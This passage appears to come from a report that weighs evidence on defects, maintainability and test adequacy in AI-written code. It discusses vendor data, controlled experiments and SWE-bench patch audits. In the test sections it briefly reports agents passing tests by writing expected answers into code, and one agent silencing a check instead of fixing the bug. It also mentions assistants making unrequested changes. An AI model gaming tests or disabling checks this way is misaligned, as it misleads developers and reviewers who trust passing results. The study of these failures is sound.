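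DORA expects the rise in instability to be temporary, part of the dip in performance that usually follows the adoption of a new technology. Its surveys give little support for this so far, since instability rose with AI adoption in both 2024 and 2025. But they don't rule it out, because many of the 2025 respondents may still have been new to the tools.

### Issues in AI and human pull requests

Companies that sell tools for software teams publish much of the other data on defects. Their datasets are often larger or more recent than those of academic studies, but each company has something to gain from a particular result.

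CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it benefits if people think AI-written code needs more review. In late 2025 it examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in the AI pull requests and 6.45 in the human ones, or about 1.7 times as many in the AI group. Knowles (2025) explains in *Study finds AI-generated code far buggier than human work* that 320 of the pull requests carried a label naming AI as co-author and the other 150 counted as human-only. CodeRabbit sorted the issues into its own categories.

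The figures by severity, from Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, are these:

| Issues per 100 pull requests | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 240 | 341 |
| Major | 257 | 447 |
| All issues | 645 | 1,083 |
| Critical or major, share of all (%) | 77 | 73 |

By the automated review's count, the average human-written pull request contained about five critical or major faults. That is hard to believe if "critical" has its usual meaning, and suggests that the review overstated the severity of the issues it found. Many of them are probably warnings that a developer would dismiss.

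The last row also qualifies CodeRabbit's statement that severity rises with AI. The AI pull requests had a larger number of severe issues because they had more issues of nearly every kind, but a slightly smaller share of their issues was severe. At the car maker, by contrast, the average defect was more severe with AI.

Some of the gap may exist because AI pull requests are longer. CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, so if the AI pull requests were 1.7 times as long as the human ones, the two groups would have the same number of issues per line. A difference that large is plausible, because the median pull request grew by about the same factor at the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output.

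Labeling errors would instead make the measured gap smaller than the true one, because some developers use AI without saying so and their pull requests may have been counted as human-written.

The types of issue are more informative than the total. AI pull requests had about 75 per cent more problems with logic and correctness, and nearly twice as many gaps in error handling, which agrees with Parris's result for suppressed exceptions. Human pull requests had more spelling mistakes and were slightly more often hard to test. Longer pull requests would tend to have more issues of every type, so length alone can't explain why the ratios differ so much. All of these issues could still be corrected before the code was merged, so the data don't show how many reached users.

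### Bugs and incidents in company records

The figures for bugs and incidents below all come from Faros, which sells software that analyses the work of engineering teams and benefits when managers worry about problems they can't see. Faros collects telemetry, meaning automatic records from the tools developers use. Its article *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* presents these records alongside DORA's results but mentions only DORA in the title, so it is easy to credit Faros' figures to DORA. DORA asked people about failed releases and did not count bugs.

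Faros reported its first results in 2025, from more than 10,000 developers, and a second set in 2026, from 22,000. The first three rows of this table give the percentage changes that Faros associates with AI. The last two follow from these by division, assuming that Faros measures size in lines.

| Change with AI (%) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98 | +16 |
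| Size of pull requests | +154 | +51 |
| Bugs per developer | +9 | +54 |
| Bugs per pull request (implied) | −45 | +33 |
| Bugs per line (implied) | −78 | −12 |

The 2026 figures could support a claim that AI makes code worse or that it makes code better, depending on the measure. There were 54 per cent more bugs per developer and 33 per cent more per pull request, but about 12 per cent fewer per line. The per-line figure is rough because it comes from dividing one average by another.

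Faros reports that growth in bugs per developer rose from 9 to 54 per cent between the two years, and calls this an acceleration. Some of the jump could come from differences between the companies in the two datasets. The figures for pull requests changed just as sharply, and Faros attributes the difference in pull request size to the make-up of the datasets.

The most alarming figure is for production incidents, which are failures in software that people are using. Faros reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 per cent, to about 3.4 times the earlier level. The practical effect depends on the starting rate, since this increase would take a company from one incident per 10,000 pull requests to three or four, or from one per 100 to three or four. Incidents also grew far more than bugs, which suggests either that more bugs now get past the checks or that companies have begun to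 record incidents they used to ignore.

DORA concludes that AI magnifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so good engineering practices offer some protection. Faros, however, found that quality declined just as much at organisations that had performed well before they adopted AI. It attributes the disagreement to method, because DORA relies on what people report and Faros uses data from their systems. The system data are the better guide to the number of bugs, although Faros has a commercial interest in finding that well-run companies are also at risk.

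More recent data are more encouraging. CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, analyzed more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026 in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in its newsletter Confident Commit. On main branches, which hold the main code, the share of builds and tests that passed had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken branches sooner.

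CircleCI reports that each automated run now includes more checks, so the recovery doesn't come from easier tests. It may reflect better models, better habits or both. But the success rate counts only failures that the checks detect, so a team's main branch could pass every check while its software issues a growing number of wrong fines. The same limit applies to the 802-developer study by He and colleagues, which found no rise in the share of pull requests later reverted, because developers revert a change only once they know it is wrong.

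CircleCI also found that the number of active runs had grown since the first quarter by 40 per cent on feature branches, where developers work on unfinished changes, and by 17 per cent on main branches. Some faulty code may never have reached the main branch, which would raise the success rate there even if the models' code had not improved.

### Production incidents and public attribution

In a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, 81 per cent of engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that Undo questioned 300 senior leaders at large US and British companies in July and August 2026. The companies, which the survey does not name, all develop critical software on complex codebases, so they are not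 typical.

The 81 per cent figure is weaker evidence about the quality of AI-written code than it seems. Suppose AI writes half of a company's code and makes mistakes at the same rate as people. If the company has five incidents in six months, each caused by one piece of code, the chance that at least one came from AI-written code is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. Almost every large company that uses AI heavily should therefore report such an incident, even if AI is no worse than its staff. It would be more useful to compare AI's share of the incidents with its share of the code.

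In the same survey, the leaders estimated that 35 per cent of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it. This may matter more for maintenance, because when such code fails, someone has to work out what it does before repairing it. The leaders also estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week on debugging and 9.8 hours on producing code. These are managers' estimates of other people's time, and Undo has a clear interest in reporting long debugging hours.

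Companies rarely say publicly that AI-written code caused a particular failure, compared with how many incidents their managers report in anonymous surveys. They have little to gain from doing so, and they may often not know whether AI wrote the code. A developer can edit a generated line, move it to another file and commit it under her own name, and the project's history then lists only her as its author. A public statement can also leave open whether AI-written code was the cause, as Microsoft's did after its November outage.

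## Whether AI-written code is harder to maintain

A count of faults describes a program as it is now, but a program with few faults can still be hard to change. Suppose a library charges different fines to children, students and other adults. One version of its program keeps the three amounts in a table. Another works them out in nested conditions, copied in both the website and the app. Both charge every reader correctly and pass every test. When the library introduces a lower fine for pensioners, a developer using the first version adds a row to the table. In the second, she has to find both copies, decide where the new condition belongs in each, and make sure she hasn't accidentally changed the students' fine.

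Maintainability is how much effort the next person needs to change code correctly. The international standard ISO 25010 defines it similarly, covering changes that improve a program, correct it or adapt it to new environments and requirements. Tests and defect density measure whether code is correct now, but poor maintainability may cause no problems until someone has to change the code. The effort also depends on who makes the change, since developers take longer to change code they have never properly read.

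### Stand-ins for effort

Researchers can measure maintainability directly by timing developers as they change the code. This is slow and expensive, so most count features of the code instead.

Complexity is the most common of these measures. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. Cognitive complexity, which the analysis tool SonarQube calculates, adds a penalty for nesting. Three simple `if` statements have a cyclomatic complexity of 4 whether they are in a row or nested. Their cognitive complexity is 3 in a row and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 when nested, because anyone reading the innermost line has to keep all three conditions in mind.

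Other measures count duplicated blocks or static-analysis warnings. Many warnings concern code smells, which are patterns, such as an unused variable, that make code harder to read or change without necessarily making it wrong. Reuse measures count how often developers call an existing function or move code to a shared place instead of writing new code.

Some of these counts track maintenance effort better than others. The amount of code has good support as a measure, and *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that treats it as a key obstacle to maintenance, perhaps the main one. Complexity is a cruder measure. A function that lists the postage rate for each of 40 countries has a high cyclomatic complexity, yet adding a 41st is easy. Warning counts are weaker still, because an unused variable takes a reader a few seconds and a tangled function can take her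 a day, but each may count as one warning. The evidence on the harm from duplication is mixed. Copies matter much more when they have to change together, like the two copies of the fine rule. Reuse is a less direct measure of effort, since it describes how people wrote the code and not how hard the result is to change.

CodeHealth, a score from the Swedish company CodeScene, combines many of these signs. The software checks each file for more than 25 code smells, such as duplicated code and deep nesting, and subtracts points from 10 for each one it finds. CodeScene calls a file healthy at 9 or above and labels it "alert" below 4. The company's researchers have reported that low-scoring files have more defects and take longer to change, and that the score agrees with experts' judgements better than SonarQube's maintainability rating does. This is more validation than most such scores have,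 but it comes from the company that sells CodeHealth.

### An experiment with 151 developers

*Echoes of AI* reports the most direct test so far of whether AI-written code is harder to maintain. Borg, the lead researcher, works at CodeScene. His team ran the test in two phases between October 2024 and January 2025, and 95 per cent of the volunteers were professional developers.

In the first phase, developers added a feature for searching recipes by time to RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines. Developers who used AI assistants produced 39 of the working solutions, and those who did not produced 37. GitHub Copilot was the most popular assistant, with 21 users, followed by ChatGPT with 13 and Cursor with nine. Nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

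In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended the search to cover cost. They had to work without AI, so the experiment measured how easily a person could build on someone else's code.

| Second change | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time (minutes) | 136 | 173 |
| Self-rated productivity (1 to 5, mean) | 3.95 | 4.06 |
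| CodeHealth afterwards (mean) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Lines run by tests (%, median) | 70 | 70 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The p-value for time is 0.56, so if AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in more than half of such experiments.

The result does not rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, the latter a slowdown of about a fifth. Borg and colleagues had aimed for 128 developers in the second phase but had 75, which gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large effect, 57 per cent for a medium one and only 17 per cent for a small one.

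Much of the measured time also had little to do with the code the developers inherited. Many were new to the Java tools, and many lost time setting up their computers. About half of all participants took breaks or worked in several sittings, so the researchers used most of these developers' own time estimates. The second task was easy enough that one developer finished it in fewer than ten lines, so awkward code had few chances to slow developers down.

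The study randomly assigned which code each developer received, but not who wrote it. Developers who preferred AI wrote the AI-assisted solutions, and this group included more Java beginners. The researchers adjusted for this in a second analysis and found a slight gain of 0.1 points in CodeHealth when the first developer was a habitual AI user. They found a larger gain when the first developer was an advanced Java programmer rather than a beginner.

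The experiment also can't show what happens over several years, in a large system, or with current agents. Borg works at CodeScene, and three of the other researchers work for Equal Experts, a consultancy that offers AI-accelerated software delivery. The team registered its hypotheses and design in advance, which limits its freedom to pick an analysis that gives a convenient result.

The amount of code added in the first phase points to a risk that the timings didn't measure. Four of the developers with AI each added more than 2,000 lines, and one submitted 10,788, mostly comments, tests and a large styling library. No developer without AI added more than 660.

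### Projects that adopted Cursor

Repository studies follow real projects for months, at the price of relying on stand-ins. He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, examined 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They belong to the group that later studied the company with the order to double its output, and an earlier version of their paper appeared in 2025 as *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?*

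The researchers dated each project's adoption of Cursor by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file in its history. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file, used the same programming language and had shown similar activity over the preceding months. They then applied difference-in-differences to each project's monthly output and to SonarQube's measurements of its code.

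The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, lines added rose to several times the level expected without Cursor, and commits rose by 55 per cent. After two months, neither was clearly higher than expected. But the quality measures did not return to their earlier level. Over the whole period, warnings were about 30 per cent higher than expected and cognitive complexity about 42 per cent higher.

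Most of the rise in warnings seems to come from the growth of the projects. In a second analysis that accounted for the size of the codebase, adopting Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, but code complexity was still about 9 per cent higher than in comparable projects.

He and colleagues also found that projects with rising complexity or warnings added fewer lines in the following month, which is some evidence that these stand-ins track effort. Rising complexity can't fully explain why the gain in speed vanished, because by their estimate it would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain. They suggest that many developers were disappointed and stopped using the tool. Lines added remained higher in the months when someone was still editing the Cursor configuration, which fits that explanation.

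### AI editors and autonomous agents

The same method gives less uniform results for autonomous agents. Agarwal and colleagues studied projects that had received at least ten pull requests, merged or not, from agents such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. They used the date of the first such pull request as the date of adoption. They separated 401 projects with no earlier trace of an AI editor from 117 that already used one. Asterisks in the table mark estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

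| Change after adoption (%) | Cursor | Agents as first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3* | +36 | +3* |
| Lines added | +29 | +77 | −6* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30 | +18 | +19* |
| Cognitive complexity | +42 | +35 | +43 |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7* | +8* | −1* |

Coding agents led to a lasting increase in output only in projects where they were the first visible AI tool. Code became more complex both in those projects and in projects that already had an AI editor, but the latter gained almost no extra speed.

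That last result is the least certain. It is based on only 73 comparison projects, and complexity in the projects with an AI editor was already unusually high two months before they adopted an agent. Something else, such as a push to build a big new feature, may have both raised complexity and led the team to try agents. The projects with AI editors were also more popular and busier, so their maintainers may have been less free to merge whatever an agent produced.

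### Issues that stay in the code

Counting warnings across a whole project can't show which ones came from AI. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) instead analyzes individual commits. The researchers collected 302,600 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects. Each commit's record named an AI tool, such as Claude or Copilot, as author or co-author. They ran static analysis on the changed files before and after each commit.

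The AI commits introduced 484,366 issues, of which 89.3 per cent were code smells, 6 per cent correctness problems and 4.7 per cent security problems. However, 91 per cent of the commits introduced no issues, while the remaining 27,677 introduced about 17 each on average. A reviewer who could identify those commits would catch nearly all the issues the analysis tools can detect.

The most common code smell was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases. The same pattern caused the currency function to record yen as dollars, so some of the problems that the tools classify as maintainability issues also cause silent errors.

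AI commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. However, they introduced more correctness and security issues than they fixed, with about 1.5 security issues introduced for each one fixed. The comparison favors AI in one respect, because an issue counted as fixed whenever it disappeared, even if the commit had replaced the code for some other reason.

Liu and colleagues then checked whether each issue was still present in the project's latest version, and 22.7 per cent were. The share barely depended on age:

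| Age of the issue | Still present (%) |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3 |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2 |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4 |
| Over 9 months | 22.8 |

Developers seem to fix an issue soon after it appears or leave it alone. If they fixed issues at a steady rate, the oldest group would have the fewest left. In one project, an exception handler that discarded every error lasted a few hours. In another, a call that could wait forever for a reply was still there more than a year after an agent added it. This reading is tentative because the groups come from different periods and partly from different projects.

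When two of the researchers checked a sample of issues by hand, about 14 per cent were false alarms, and the label "still present" or "gone" was wrong in about 15 per cent of cases. The study also has no comparison group of human commits. Developers leave code smells behind too, and without knowing how many survive in handwritten code, nobody can say whether a survival rate of 22.7 per cent is high.

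### Reuse and refactoring in company data

GitClear, which sells software for analysing code changes, worked with the toolmaker GitKraken to examine 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplication rose by 81 per cent over that period, while moved code, GitClear's sign of reuse, fell by 70 per cent. Changes to code untouched for over a year fell by 74 per cent. New code also contained 35 per cent fewer calls to existing functions and 47 per cent more constructs that suppress errors.

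Trends over time can't by themselves show that AI caused these changes, and GitClear benefits when managers worry about code they can't inspect. AI contributed to only about a quarter of the commits, so it would need a very strong effect to cause such changes alone. Some of the falls may also come from people writing more new code. If a team's weekly total grows from 1,000 lines to 3,000 while it keeps moving 100 lines a week, the moved share drops from 10 per cent to 3.3 per cent, even though the team is tidying up as much as before.

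The duplication figure seems to conflict with the Cursor and agent studies, which found no clear change, but the thresholds differ. GitClear counts any five repeated lines in a row, whereas SonarQube usually requires ten statements or 100 tokens. An assistant that rewrites a six-line helper function in every file would raise GitClear's figure and leave SonarQube's unchanged.

The increase in error suppression is easier to believe, because Parris and Liu's team found much the same thing using other methods. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, says maintainers will eventually have to work out which error handling somebody added for a reason and which the AI added for convenience. He also notes that the growth in duplication has recently slowed.

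### Why the experiment and the repository studies can both be right

The experiment found no sign of harm and the repository studies found plenty, but they measured different things. Every developer in the experiment's first phase had to build the same feature, whereas in a real project a team with AI builds more. Suppose a program has 10,000 lines and 200 warnings, and after a year with AI it has 13,000 lines and 260 warnings. There are still 20 warnings per 1,000 lines, so a developer who opens one file finds code of the same quality as before and needs about as long to change it. But the team has 30 per cent more code to search, update and keep secure, with no more people to do it. The experiment measured the effort of changing a given piece of code, while the repository totals are closer to measuring the effort of maintaining the whole program. On this view, much of the extra burden comes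 from having a bigger program.

After accounting for size, the Cursor projects were still 9 per cent more complex. That need not contradict the experiment either, since a difference of that size could easily have gone undetected among 75 developers making one small change. The harm may also build up. A function that is slightly too complicated delays the next developer by a minute or two, and it may take dozens of changes before anyone notices.

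Neither approach reveals much about architecture, meaning how the parts of a large system fit together. RecipeFinder is too small to have much architecture, and warnings mostly concern individual lines and functions. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh. Of these, 68.6 per cent agreed that AI-generated solutions may harm a system's architecture in the long run, though the word "may" makes that statement easy to agree with. Some respondents described AI helping them restructure old code and write tests, while others described rework after an assistant made changes nobody asked for.

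### When the next maintainer is an agent

AI agents now often make the next change to a piece of code, and researchers can test them without recruiting hundreds of developers. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark for long-term maintenance, defines maintainability as whether code still works correctly after future modifications.

Each task in the benchmark starts from an old version of a real project and uses the tests from a later version as the goal. One agent, the "architect", studies the failing tests and writes down what is missing. A second agent, the "programmer", changes the code. The benchmark then reruns the tests, and the cycle repeats until they pass or the agents run out of rounds. The published release contains 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

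Repeated testing reveals regressions, where a feature that worked in one round fails in a later one. Across 20 models from eight providers, all from March 2026 or earlier, the agents struggled to keep the code sound as it evolved, and they did worst at avoiding regressions.

But agents may fail in a late round either because their earlier work was hard to build on or because the later requirement was harder. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes. The researchers took real tasks from four existing benchmarks, deleted the bodies of the functions involved, and had an agent write new ones. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests for the existing behaviour without already solving the task. The same agent then attempted the original task twice, once starting from the human code and once from its own. Because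 the task was the same both times, any consistent gap had to come from who wrote the starting code.

Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gap was for the model GLM 4.7, which solved 45.2 per cent of one set of professional tasks on human code and 32 per cent on its own code. Across the four models, the average drop was about 4 percentage points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring. Attempts at the same task on human and agent code usually had the same outcome, but when they differed, the attempt on human code was the successful one 64 per cent of the time. The researchers ran each attempt only once, so chance explains some of the individual gaps, and the smallest benchmark had only 16 tasks in common across the models.

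Complexity and similar metrics, the usual stand-ins for maintainability, mostly failed to predict when agent code would cause problems for the next agent. The clearest signals were small differences in how the code validated its input and handled errors. For example, two functions can pass the same tests but treat an empty date differently, which matters only when someone builds on them. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best-known models in the study, and may write code with fewer of these problems or handle them better.

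Some evidence links CodeHealth, a code-quality score, to how safely AI can change code. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 correct Python programs from programming contests, half with a CodeHealth score of at least 9 and half below. They asked six language models to refactor the programs, and also gave a sample of 1,000 to the agent Claude Code. Refactoring should leave behaviour unchanged, so they counted any program that failed its tests afterwards as broken.

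The models broke healthy programs 15 to 30 per cent less often than unhealthy ones. CodeHealth also predicted breakage better than a program's length did, and better than how predictable the code was to the model.

The programs were only 60 to 120 lines long, and none belonged to a larger project or had to keep working for years. Harder contest problems may lead to messier and more fragile solutions, in which case cleaning up the code would lower the risk by less than these figures indicate. Borg and Tornhill both work for CodeScene, which gains customers if companies use the score to decide where AI is safe to use. A company that wants to use it that way could first check whether low-scoring files account for more of its own failed AI changes.

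## What automated tests and checks catch

Tests work best in refactoring, the task that Borg and Tornhill's team gave their models, because the old version of the program shows what the correct behavior is. Much maintenance changes what a program does, though, and then a person has to decide what the correct behavior is.

### What a passing test proves

A fault can pass tests either because no test uses an input where the fault changes the output, or because the expected answer contains the same mistake as the code.

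In the library's program, a test in which a book is returned one day late will pass whether the code uses `>` or `>=`. A developer who wrongly believes that a book returned on its due date is late will write a test that expects a fine for it, and the faulty code will pass.

Routine completion rarely has this problem. A wrong database call, for example, fails on almost any input, and the correct behavior is clear. With new logic, a fault often affects only a few inputs, and the expected answer is in doubt.

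If 5 per cent of books are returned on their due date, ten returns picked at random have about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of those cases. For a fault that affects one input in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of triggering it at least once, and the tests still have to detect the wrong result.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits 33 studies of how researchers judge automatic repairs. It points out that a test can run a changed line without checking the result. Coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, is therefore weak evidence on its own. A recorded pass can also be wrong. In one audit the paper describes, correcting the program that reads test logs changed the verdict on 79 patches in a single benchmark.

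### When one model writes the code and its tests

Agents often write tests along with their code. If the model has misread the request, its tests are likely to contain the same misreading.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, gave short programming tasks to five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept the cases where the code was wrong. Each model then wrote tests for that code, either in the same conversation or in a fresh one that contained only the task description. Tests written in the same conversation detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent for tests written from the description alone.

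Both sets of tests ran at least 95 per cent of the code's lines, so coverage didn't reveal the difference between them. Asking a model that could see the code to reason step by step, or to double-check its tests, didn't close the gap. The detection rates are low partly because the researchers deliberately kept faults that are hard to detect, and small exercises differ greatly from a bank's payment system. Still, even the independent tests missed three quarters of the faults.

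*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) shows how this happens with a Java example. A method was supposed to treat the text "abc" as equal to the same three letters stored in a different kind of text object. The faulty version returned "false", and a model that read it wrote a test expecting "false". The test would fail once someone corrected the method.

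Zhao and colleagues had 11 models from 2025 write tests for 318 Java methods with documented bugs, and varied what the models could see. The table gives the average number of methods for which a model wrote at least one test that exposed the bug.

| What the model saw | Methods with a bug-finding test (of 318) |
|---|---|
| The faulty method | 45 |
| The faulty method and a description of its purpose | 52 |
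| Only the method's name, inputs and surrounding code | 55 |
| The description, without the faulty method | 73 |

Hiding the faulty code during test writing helped more than adding a description of the method next to it. A model had written those descriptions from the faulty code, after being told to work out what the method was meant to do. A maintainer can get much of this benefit with little effort by having a new session write the tests from the original request, before any code exists.

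Coverage is also a poor guide to how well AI-written tests catch bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that coverage correlated moderately with bug detection when models wrote the tests from correct code, but not when they wrote them from faulty code.

Agents also use such tests to revise their own work. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) used AI-written tests to judge AI-written repairs. Of the 229 first attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed these tests, 50 failed the developers' tests, which the model had not seen. When the model kept revising its code against the AI-written tests, 251 patches passed them, but 64 of those failed the developers' tests. Revision therefore added 22 patches that passed the AI-written tests, but only eight more that passed both sets. Agents also sometimes pass a test without doing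 the task, for instance by writing the expected answer into the code.

Tests that a model writes for its own code are still useful. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) examined a 21,000-line program that Claude models wrote over several weeks, including every test. Leith searched the session transcripts for test runs that failed and then passed after an edit, which do not appear in the project's commit history. In 15 of 105 code-generation events, Claude introduced an error, which its own tests led it to correct before committing the code.

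Only four of those errors were in the program's own logic. Eight were in new tests, and in the other three Claude had changed the code correctly but not updated older tests to match. When an AI-written test fails, the test itself may well be at fault, and an agent that always changes the code would sometimes break working code. The count includes only errors that a test caught. A misreading shared by the code and its tests would have been counted as a clean event, so 14.3 per cent is a minimum for this project. The data come from one project by one user, and some transcripts were lost.

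### Plausible-but-wrong patches

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, avoids the problem of shared misreadings because people wrote its tests. It contains 500 real repair requests from open-source Python projects. An agent gets a request and the code as it stood at the time, and returns a patch. The benchmark then runs hidden tests from the developers' own fix. But the developers wrote these tests to check that fix, and a different, wrong patch can also pass them.

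Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed for their fix. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests, 68 patches (7.8 per cent) failed. They then had a model write tests to find differences in behaviour between each agent's patch and the developers' fix, and these tests found differences for 260 patches (29.6 per cent).

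A different result is not always wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, often because the request didn't specify the behaviour in question. Extrapolating from the 22 definite errors, they estimate that about 11 per cent of the passing patches were wrong. If all the undecided cases were also wrong, the share would be about 30 per cent.

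One of the wrong patches resembles the currency function. A mathematics library had a check that rejected points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected valid points. The developers corrected the check, while the agent switched it off in that mode, so the error message disappeared and the library began to accept invalid points.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a model to strengthen the benchmark's tests. The model first wrote tests for code near each fix that the existing tests didn't run. It then wrote wrong patches that still passed, and further tests to reject them. In one task, a program had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that didn't convert numeric passwords to text. The new test used other kinds of password, and all 25 failed.

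The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, or 19.78 per cent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent because 83 of its 394 solved tasks no longer counted. Yu and colleagues inspected 100 rejected patches and found wrong logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35.

Stronger tests can also reject correct work. The researchers found that their new tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix, and they rewrote or removed those parts. When they excluded those tasks, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches, or about 15 per cent. A reasonable estimate is therefore that between one in seven and one in five of these patches was wrong. The patches date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may do better.

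OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents the opposite problem in the original tests, which rejected some correct patches. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its older models had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent. One test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so correct patches that used another name failed. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the developers' fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

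These flaws don't cancel out. About 82 of the 500 tasks have tests that reject some correct patches, while others have tests that accept wrong ones, and a model that has memorised a fix can pass either kind. The benchmark's pass rate is therefore a rough way to compare models and a poor estimate of how many of a company's bug reports an agent would resolve.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers also reject patches for reasons that no test covers. In a study METR published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI pull requests, most of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They would not have merged about half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

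Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68 per cent of them. METR scaled the AI results to this baseline, so a model with a 34 per cent approval rate would score 50. After this adjustment, the AI patches' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below their automated test score.

METR recorded the main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the reported problem, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons are failures of the tests, because the tests were not meant to judge style. The figure of one half therefore overestimates the share of patches that are plausible but wrong.

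The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 produced fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing patches fell short on code quality, so its approval rate was barely higher. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and could not respond to feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a pull request after review. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Many of the quality rejections would probably disappear after a round of comments, because requests to shorten a function or follow a naming convention are easy to act on. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

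### Seven checks on one fault

Teams can use stronger checks than the ordinary tests described so far. The currency function is a useful example for comparing them because it passes its existing test even though it uses an exchange rate of 1.0 whenever the rate service is down. The table gives the result of each check in its usual form and how the check would have to change to expose the fault.

| Check | Usual result | What would expose the fault |
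|---|---|---|
| Type checking | Passes | A separate type for rates that came from the service |
| Static analysis | Often passes | A rule against replacing a failure with a fixed value |
| Property-based testing | Passes | Test cases in which the service is down |
| Mutation testing | Shows that nothing checks the fallback | A decision on what should happen in an outage |
| Comparing old and new versions | Passes on normal days | Cases from an outage |
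| Fault injection | Passes if the team only looks for crashes | A check of the booked amounts |
| Staged release | Passes | An alert for invoices without a real rate |

No check exposes the fault unless someone has thought about outages. The checks differ in how strongly they prompt a developer to think about them, and in the resources they require.

### Type checking and static analysis

A type checker reads the code without running it and confirms that each operation receives the right kind of value, such as a number where the program needs a number. It would catch a fallback of "unknown", because a program can't sensibly multiply an amount by a word. But a fallback of 1.0 is a number, just like a real exchange rate, so the currency function passes.

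A team can make the types more specific, for example by defining a `ServiceRate` type and using it only for rates the service has returned. The type checker would then reject a bare 1.0. An agent could still get past it by writing `ServiceRate(1.0)`, but a reviewer is more likely to notice a line that labels an invented number as a real rate.

Seven of the 100 wrong patches that Yu and colleagues inspected had type mismatches like the numeric password. Type checking could have caught some of these if the projects had declared their types, but it would have caught few of the 82 patches with wrong or incomplete logic.

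Static analysis looks for suspicious patterns in code. A common rule warns about code that catches every kind of exception, so it wouldn't flag the currency function, which catches only `ConnectionError`. Parris's scanner probably would, but the team would then have to separate that warning from those about harmless fallbacks.

Static analysis is more dependable for known security flaws, which have recognisable patterns. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), seven agent systems produced 1,030 patches and programs for security tasks. The researchers applied a security scanner and a risk score to those that passed the functional checks, then reviewed the flagged cases by hand. They confirmed 170 silent failures, or 16.5 per cent of all runs. In one case, an agent had to repair code that ran commands built from a user's input. It added a length limit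 and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input, but the scanner flagged the command.

Nearly half of the 170 failures were omissions, where the agent left out a necessary safeguard. The true number may be higher, because the researchers reviewed only what the tools flagged. All seven systems used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now obsolete, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents.

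### Property-based testing

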